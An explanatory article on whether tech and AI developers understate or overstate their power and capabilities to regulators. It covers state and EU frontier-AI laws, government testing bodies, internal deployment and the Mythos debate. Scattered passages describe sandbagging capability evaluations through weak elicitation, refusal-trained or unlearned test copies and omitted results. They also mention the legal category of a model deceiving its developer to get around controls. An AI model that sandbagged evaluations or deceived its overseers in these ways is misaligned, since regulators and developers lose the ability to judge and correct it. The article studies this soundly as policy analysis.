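# Understatement of Power and Capability by Technology Firms Facing Regulators

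## What it means for a firm to understate itself to a regulator

In August 2014 Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Facebook staff knew that the technical means to do so already existed, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

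Governments that oversee technology firms rely largely on what the firms tell them. A competition authority asks a company how many users it has and whom it competes with. An agency concerned with artificial intelligence asks a developer what its newest system can do. The firm knows things that the regulator needs to know but doesn't, which economists call information asymmetry. A firm that expects new taxes, new rules or a break-up has an obvious reason to exploit this asymmetry. Critics have long suspected the large technology companies of doing so, and the companies that build AI now face the same suspicion.

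Understatement is any act or silence that leads a regulator to think a firm is less powerful, or its systems less capable, than the firm has reason to believe. Regulators here include legislators drafting a bill, government testers, and agencies that can impose fines. The definition covers a firm that had a strong suspicion and left it unchecked, but not one that made an honest mistake with no grounds for knowing better.

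A firm may understate its influence or its capability. Influence is a firm's hold over markets, users or public life, and people usually measure it by market share or number of users. Capability is what an AI system can do when competent people try to get its best performance. A firm can have much of one and little of the other. A company with a few hundred customers might own a model that can break into bank networks, while a social network with two billion users might run on ordinary software. Outsiders can often find evidence of influence in market surveys and rivals' complaints, but much of the evidence about capability is internal to the developer. Facebook's answer in 2014 bore on influence because the Commission was assessing how the merger would affect competition, even though the answer sounds like a statement about technology.

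### Five forms

Understatement can take at least five forms. The examples are invented.

- A false statement: a platform with 60 million users in a country tells the ministry that it has 35 million.
- Silence: a developer's staff find that a new model can write working malware, and the developer's next report to the agency leaves this out.
- A true but flattering measure: a search engine that handles nine-tenths of all searches describes itself as holding 4 percent of the world's advertising.
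- Not looking: a developer drops a weapons test from its schedule and then says, truthfully, that it has no evidence that its model can help to make weapons.
- Pointing to a rival: a company called to a hearing about its dominance at home talks mostly about a foreign competitor that is about to overtake it.

Only the false statement is plainly a lie, and it is the easiest to punish because an investigator can compare it with the firm's records. The search engine company has said nothing untrue, since it does compete with television for advertising money, and competition lawyers seriously disagree about whether all advertising is the right market to measure. Silence is understatement if it leaves the regulator with too low an estimate, even where no law required the firm to disclose the missing fact, though nobody can then fine the firm for it. Pointing to a rival may be accurate, in which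 case it is understatement only if the regulator ends up with a lower estimate of the firm's power or capability than the firm's own.

The developer that skipped the weapons test is harder to judge because it has no result to hide. Whether it understated anything depends on what else it knew. If an earlier, weaker model had come close to failing the same test, the developer had reason to believe that the new one would fail, and its truthful statement is misleading. If it had no such sign, it was careless at most.

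### When understatement is strategic

Understatement is strategic when a firm does it to avoid regulation. Anyone who makes that charge has to show that people in the firm knew the larger figure or had good reason to believe it, that the firm conveyed less than that to the regulator, and that it did so to escape or delay a rule.

A firm's knowledge is recorded in documents such as test logs, slides and e-mails, but the team that holds them may not be the team that answers the government's questions. To show a gap between what the firm knew and what it told the regulator, an investigator has to compare the same quantity at the same date. The investigator can't use a test result from March to show that a developer concealed something in January.

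Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, because ordinary work leaves records of what people knew and said but seldom of why they said it. A missing test result looks the same from outside whether the developer feared a new law, wanted to keep a method from competitors, worried about giving criminals instructions, or left the form to a lawyer who never spoke to the engineers. The law accepts some of these reasons. California's AI statute, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Firms also have reasons to look strong, since that attracts investors and customers.

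In the Facebook case, the European Commission established that staff knew of the matching method and that the company knew it mattered to the review. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent" but left open whether it was intentional. It did not have to decide, because EU merger rules allow fines for either. Direct proof of motive might be an internal message linking the wording of an answer to a pending bill. Without such proof, an investigator has to argue from patterns, such as a company giving investors a high figure and a legislature a low one in the same month, and these patterns usually have more than one explanation.

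### Terms used of AI systems

The AI models that concern regulators consist of many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a developer tunes by running huge quantities of text and other data through the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For common designs, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (short pieces of text processed in training) and then by six. Training a model with one trillion weights on fifteen trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

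Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is only a rough measure of capability, since a developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

A capability evaluation is a more direct measure. It tests whether a model can do something, especially something dangerous such as hacking or helping to make weapons. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance, including the tools they give it, the time they allow, and whether they first remove the training that makes it refuse. If a model breaks into a practice network on one attempt in five, testers who allow a single attempt will record a success rate of 20 percent. Testers who allow ten independent attempts will see at least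 one success about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Both figures are accurate, but an attacker can try ten times. Weak elicitation matters so much to arguments about understatement because it gives a low score without anyone writing down anything false.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much internal use can differ from public use. Employees may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's own code or start training runs. When a developer releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors begin to notice what it can do. Outsiders don't see internal use, so regulators cannot find out independently which systems exist or how capable they are. Kwon and Casper contrast this with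 nuclear plants, where US government inspectors sit on site with live access to monitoring data.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Some laws replace that loose description with a numerical threshold above which extra duties apply.

### The laws

Three American states and the European Union have laws aimed at these companies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the model for the state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the law's purpose in terms of an evidence dilemma: a government that acts early, on thin evidence, may entrench bad rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed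 to ease this dilemma by making developers produce evidence.

The statute, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training count toward the total. The invented model above, at 9 × 10^25, is just below the threshold, and a further round of 2 × 10^25 would put it over. A "large frontier developer" has heavier duties and is defined as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

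A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

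All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either results in death or injury. Developers must also report when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause that comes closest to covering understatement forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

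New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 adopt most of this, including both thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The period for reporting an incident starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or, if earlier, when it has enough facts to reasonably believe so.

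Illinois went further with the first state law to require independent audits of these developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and sees unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The audit covers the section of the Act that requires a developer to publish and follow its framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and report on internal use. It does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in another section. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

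The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is ten times lower and creates only a presumption. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* then lets the developer argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This gives a company a lawful opportunity to play down its own model, though the Commission must reject unsubstantiated arguments. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers of models that stay in the category must test them, including by adversarial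 testing, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement in August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, impose fines, and order a model off the market.

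| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for heavier duties | Deadline for incident reports | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 | above $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 | above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | above 10^26 | above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
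| EU AI Act | above 10^25 (presumption) | none | "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |

How well any of this catches understatement is a separate matter from what the texts require.

### The testing bodies

Two governments also employ their own staff to test models. In the United States, they work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is the industry's main contact with the federal government on testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and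 xAI that cover testing before release.

The White House has become more involved in this work. In August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, it settled the details of voluntary tests of hacking ability (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework for those tests was still unpublished the following month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

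The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its own researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release. Like the American center, it relies on access that developers agree to give, so what its testers can find depends partly on which version of a model they receive and how long they have to test it.

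### Three views of AI developers

Some people who follow the AI industry think developers understate what their systems can do in order to delay or weaken regulation. Others think developers exaggerate it, because investors, customers and governments reward the appearance of power. A third view is that governments lack information mainly for reasons other than developers' wish to avoid regulation, such as immature tests and secrecy for security or commercial reasons.

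## The case that AI developers understate their capabilities

People who think AI developers understate their capabilities usually start with models that nobody outside the companies can use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), an Axios article, Mills reported that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some people in the debate want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

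Most companies have unreleased products, so a gap like this isn't understatement in itself. It becomes understatement if regulators judge a developer by its public models and the developer lets them. Mills's sources said the models were held back for safety, and none of those she quotes mentioned regulators. In the replies she printed, neither company disputed the gap. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

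Earlier gaps between developing a model and releasing it are better documented. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) collected the little public evidence in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, for commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer for building the next model than as a product. And if the first company to reach some level of capability can take most of the market, a developer has reason not to sell access to its best model, because doing so helps rivals catch up. Both reasons would apply even to a developer that gave no thought to regulators, but regulators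 would know just as little about its best models as if it had hidden them on purpose.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suggests a strategic motive for this silence. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) predicted that the leaders of a company that built artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, would try to keep it secret while using it to build stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash and competitors, and "privately, they might also be afraid of getting shut down or otherwise slowed." His precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it exists. Of these writers,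 Kokotajlo comes closest to accusing developers of strategic understatement, but he is forecasting their motives, and regulation is one of several fears he lists.

Besides keeping whole models secret, a company could "sandbag" tests for dangerous capabilities by arranging for a low score. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) asked how governments could prevent this. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. They suggested that a company could put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, give outside testers a weaker version or one trained to refuse, skip the relevant tests, or leave out the key results. It could also train the model to unlearn the dangerous skill. The low score would then be correct for the model tested, and would mislead only if the company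 kept another copy with the skill intact. Barnett and Scher posed this as a research question and named no company that had done it.

### The jurisdiction loop

Kwon and Casper's paper on internal deployment contains the most careful argument that the law itself makes understatement easy. They point out that an agency normally works out whether its law covers an activity, then compels the firm to disclose information, assesses whether the firm complies, and finally enforces the law. If a model never leaves the company that made it, the agency can fail to get past the first step.

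A hypothetical developer, Halden, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Halden uses the model to write code and design its successor, and has never sold access to it.

1. The agency may demand information only from firms that its law covers.
2. Whether the law covers Halden depends on facts such as the model's training compute, its capabilities, what Halden uses it for and whether Halden has deployed it.
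3. Halden doesn't sell the model, so no outsiders see it at work and only Halden has the facts.
4. To get the facts, the agency would have to demand them, and it can't do that until it has shown that the law covers Halden.

Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, but the department can't make that request if it doesn't know which company to ask. The bill also forbids developers to deploy a system without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would never apply to Halden. In Kwon and Casper's view, a company could run a very capable system internally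 for years, until an employee spoke up or the company released it.

Strictly speaking, the loop is a problem of detection. Halden would arguably be obliged to cooperate with the department from the start and would be breaking the law if it refused, but nobody would know.

How much this matters depends on the company. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that New York's registration requirement partly solves the problem, but California has no register. Officials hardly need one to know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models. A laboratory with nothing to sell fits Halden better. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, has announced "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that its earlier systems will very likely stay inside the company. If such a laboratory earned too little to meet California's revenue test, it would also legally escape the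 state's heavier duties, however capable its models were.

Officials face a similar circular problem with the well-known companies. A register lists which developers exist but not which models they are running, and officials can't request test results for a model they have never heard of. The quarterly reports on internal use in California and New York ought to help, but the statutes require only summaries, without the underlying test data, and provide no way to verify them. Both states also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

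The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosure. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day through February and connects it to more tools. By March the system may be much more capable, even though the company could truthfully classify each change as too small to report.

In Europe, developers must give the authorities a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. Kwon and Casper found that for a model kept inside the company, the authorities mostly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The European Commission can demand more, but it has to know what to ask for.

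Kwon and Casper show that developers could use the loop to hide a model, but they name no company that has done so, and they accept that developers have real trade secrets to protect. They do think that developers have a strong incentive to leave things as they are, because a company that automates scarce and expensive work gains an advantage over its rivals and will arrange its activities to keep it.

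### Warnings from inside and outside the companies

If outsiders can't see the models, employees are the obvious source of information about them. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

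"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, says the companies have "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems", only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. It adds, "We do not think they can all be relied upon to share it voluntarily." According to the letter, staff could not easily disclose the information themselves, because broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, whereas much of what worried them was legal. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to protect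 people who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter is good evidence that people with inside knowledge distrusted their employers on this point. It gives no example of a capability that a company had concealed, perhaps because the signatories knew of none or because their agreements forbade them to disclose one. It also predates the state laws. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

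The broadest support comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had guidance from more than a hundred experts, including nominees of over thirty countries. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the model's results in internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Independent researchers can't build a comparable model to study instead, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

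Bengio and colleagues don't blame this on a wish to escape regulation, however. They go into most detail on training data, where they list legitimate reasons for silence, such as protecting intellectual property and making models more secure. They add that silence can also hide bad practice, but their example is the use of copyrighted material, which has little to do with capability.

These sources agree partly because some of the same people wrote or endorsed them. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also endorsed the 2024 letter, and Stephen Casper and Charlotte Stix both belong to the Safety Report's writing group. Their shared claim that governments lack information is still convincing, because the laws and the companies' own statements support it. None of the sources proves that a developer held something back to avoid a rule.

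### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

Critics often cite a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to European Commission and Council officials in September 2022 as an example of what a developer has told lawmakers about its own model. Perrigo obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it in Time (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and added that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways.

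The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "high-risk" as a legal term for AI systems in certain contexts, such as immigration, critical infrastructure and education, according to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023). These systems would have to meet requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight, and providers would have to put them through a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification. A model like GPT-3, which can draft a poem or sort job applications, did not fit this scheme, and lawmakers were still working out how to include such models in 2022.

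OpenAI objected to two of their attempts. One, from the French presidency of the Council, would have exempted a provider of general-purpose systems if it explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption and feared losing it under this clause. It also warned lawmakers that the clause would reward companies for not studying how people might misuse their models, because a company that did so would acquire such reasons and lose its exemption. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers that regularly assessed misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

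The other attempt, an amendment in a report by two European Parliament committees, would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text that could pass for human writing. OpenAI replied that this might cover both GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E because they were "theoretically capable" of such output, and that the draft's separate rules on disclosing AI-generated content were enough.

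The critics Perrigo consulted saw a familiar kind of lobbying. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate". The version Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment about human-looking text and gave providers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request.

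The sentence about GPT-3 is weak evidence of understatement, because it is a claim about how to classify a system under a draft law, which officials could check against the draft. OpenAI also conceded that the model could serve high-risk purposes, named law, medicine, politics and finance among the fields where it gave proposed uses extra scrutiny, and admitted that people might mistake the model's output for human text. A reader of its paper would not have thought GPT-3 less capable than OpenAI did. Others reached a similar view of the law. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), by October 2022 the US government was telling the EU that suppliers often can't see how customers use their systems, and that risk-management duties for all of them would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible to meet. The US government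 also had an interest in protecting American companies.

OpenAI's silence about newer models in the paper is harder to defend. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, so if the model had been available internally for six months, as Stix and colleagues mention, OpenAI had it by about September 2022, when it sent the paper. In the paper, OpenAI names GPT-3, DALL·E and the programming model Codex. It says generally that capabilities will keep advancing and that new high-risk uses will emerge, but it doesn't mention that a much stronger model existed or soon would. Officials could have used the information. ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise in 2023, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. If officials thought GPT-3 was the best model OpenAI had, the omission meets the definition of understatement by silence. It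 is unclear whether the omission was strategic, because companies rarely announce unfinished products in a comment on a draft law, and nobody has produced a document showing why OpenAI left GPT-4 out.

The final AI Act was less favorable to OpenAI than the 2023 headlines suggested. It does not treat models like GPT-3 as high-risk by default, but it sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, even those that pose no systemic risk, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) describe in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* acknowledges that the law applies to general-purpose models like its own.

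### Why show off a model you want to hide?

The strongest objection to this view comes from the developers' recent conduct. Mills notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly presented mathematical results from their unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A company that wanted governments to think it weak would keep such models out of sight. Anyone drafting a bill in late 2026 would have known from the news that these companies had better models than the public ones.

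Those who suspect understatement can reply that a company may publicize a result and still withhold whatever would trigger a duty. Kwon and Casper write that information about internal systems reaches outsiders "only when companies choose to disclose". A company will choose what flatters it. Someone who reads the proof learns that the model is extraordinarily good at mathematics, but not how many operations went into training it, whether it can change the company's own code, or how it did when testers asked it to break into a network. Kokotajlo proposes fuller disclosure. He wants companies to promise that, once their models reach certain scores, they will publish their best internal results on every capability measure of interest. He would also have them give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all the models they use internally.

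The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the view in another way, because if both silence and publicity are compatible with understatement, neither is evidence of it. A company that displays a model also loses some of the loop's protection, since an agency that can request test results now knows the system exists. A better test would be to compare the summaries of internal risk that developers send to California with their own test records, but the summaries are confidential.

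## The case that AI developers advertise or exaggerate their capabilities

Many companies advertise products before customers can buy them, and people who think AI developers exaggerate see displays of unreleased models as the same kind of advertising.

Exaggeration, the opposite of understatement, is a claim that leads an audience to think a system is more capable than the firm has reason to believe. A true claim is only advertising, however heavily the firm promotes it. A developer that truthfully advertises a dangerous capability gives regulators information they need, while one that invents a danger wastes their time and may lead them to adopt unnecessary rules.

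Some critics think AI developers exaggerate their capabilities to raise money and win customers. Others think developers stress danger to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which these critics call regulatory capture.

### Claims made to investors

Developers have to pay for a frontier model long before it earns anything, so they raise money from investors by forecasting what it will earn. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public and boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion. A total addressable market is what a company would earn if it won every customer it could conceivably serve, and $30 trillion is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Investors will believe such a figure only if they expect AI to do a large share of the world's paid work.

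Lawyers call inflated claims about AI "AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with promoting AI capabilities they could not substantiate. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to train its investment models, but it had not. Global Predictions had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

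Private lawsuits are more common. According to *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026), investors filed 51 AI-related securities class actions in the US in five years, and a large majority alleged that a company had overstated its AI. Weiner, who heads the North American securities litigation practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, gives the example of Innodata, a data engineering company. In early 2024, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) accused Innodata of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. The shares fell 30 percent and a class action followed.

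These cases show that some firms exaggerate their AI to investors, but they are weak evidence about frontier developers, because Delphia and Global Predictions gave investment advice and Innodata supplies data. A class action is also only an allegation. Weiner observes that many recent disputes are about whether the AI improves the company's profits, not whether it exists. A frontier developer would find it harder to lie about a model it sells, because millions of customers can try it, but they can't check claims about an unreleased model in the same way.

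### Unreleased models on display

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The manuscripts therefore cover fewer than one in ten of those problems, and someone who read only the successes would overrate the model's reliability.

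The successes are still real. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Mathematical results are an unusually honest form of advertising because outsiders can verify them without access to the system that produced them.

Anthropic's latest display of capability is harder to judge. On November 30, the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect privacy for decades. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Someone who read only the headline might have thought the encryption was broken, but cryptographers, who understood the limitation, were still alarmed enough to form an emergency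 review group.

### Models too dangerous to release

Skeptics of such announcements often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI described in February 2019. Citing fears of malicious use, OpenAI released only a small version, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution now seems excessive because GPT-2 is much weaker than later models, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was exaggerating. It had called the staged release an experiment and could not have known in February what people would do with the model.

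Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2, did something similar on a larger scale in 2026. On April 7, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software in a program called Project Glasswing. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

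Many people doubted the Mythos announcement because they couldn't test the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one skeptic who said that it "smells overhyped" and wanted to know how much help humans had given. The podcast host Rob Wiblin made an alarmed video about Mythos within days, but later put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

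The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving fast. Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review starts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", which referred to finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. An attacker needs both skills, but a model can improve at one without improving much at the other.

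To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored as well as the trend predicted for a model released about seven months later (90 percent confidence interval, three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some skeptics considered just as good, was about three months ahead of the trend (interval, one to five months). In one of the British institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

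Epoch AI also explains why the skeptics had thought otherwise. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy, so both models scored near the maximum and looked equal.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. No public benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations had recorded. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organizations that search much harder will find more flaws even if their tools are no better. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

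The partners' reports don't settle the matter either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. Its practical advantage may be that it saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws are serious.

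Anthropic was therefore right about exploitation, but the public evidence doesn't settle the other half of its claim. Calling that half an exaggeration would require knowing that the company's own tests gave it reason for doubt. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that, if they became widely available, companies would have to patch software much faster.

In June, two months after the restriction began, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. The company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave Anthropic's partners time to look for flaws before attackers had similar tools, which was the company's stated purpose, though a cynic could also call it a marketing campaign.

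### The regulatory capture charge

Large firms usually lobby against regulation, but some rules help them because the cost of compliance is largely fixed. Suppose a safety law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, and a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 percent. The large company might gladly pay if the law drove the start-up out of business. To get the law passed, it would have to convince legislators that AI is dangerous, so it would gain from making its own models look powerful.

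David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of this since October 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay arguing that too many people pretend AI can't threaten humanity. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported.

The charge became more specific a year later. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected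 that the draft's compute threshold was about a hundred times too low to single out the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* explains.

On November 30, Amodei published an outline of the legislation he wanted, and Sacks called it obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, arguing that the costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the motive is commercial, because Anthropic needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

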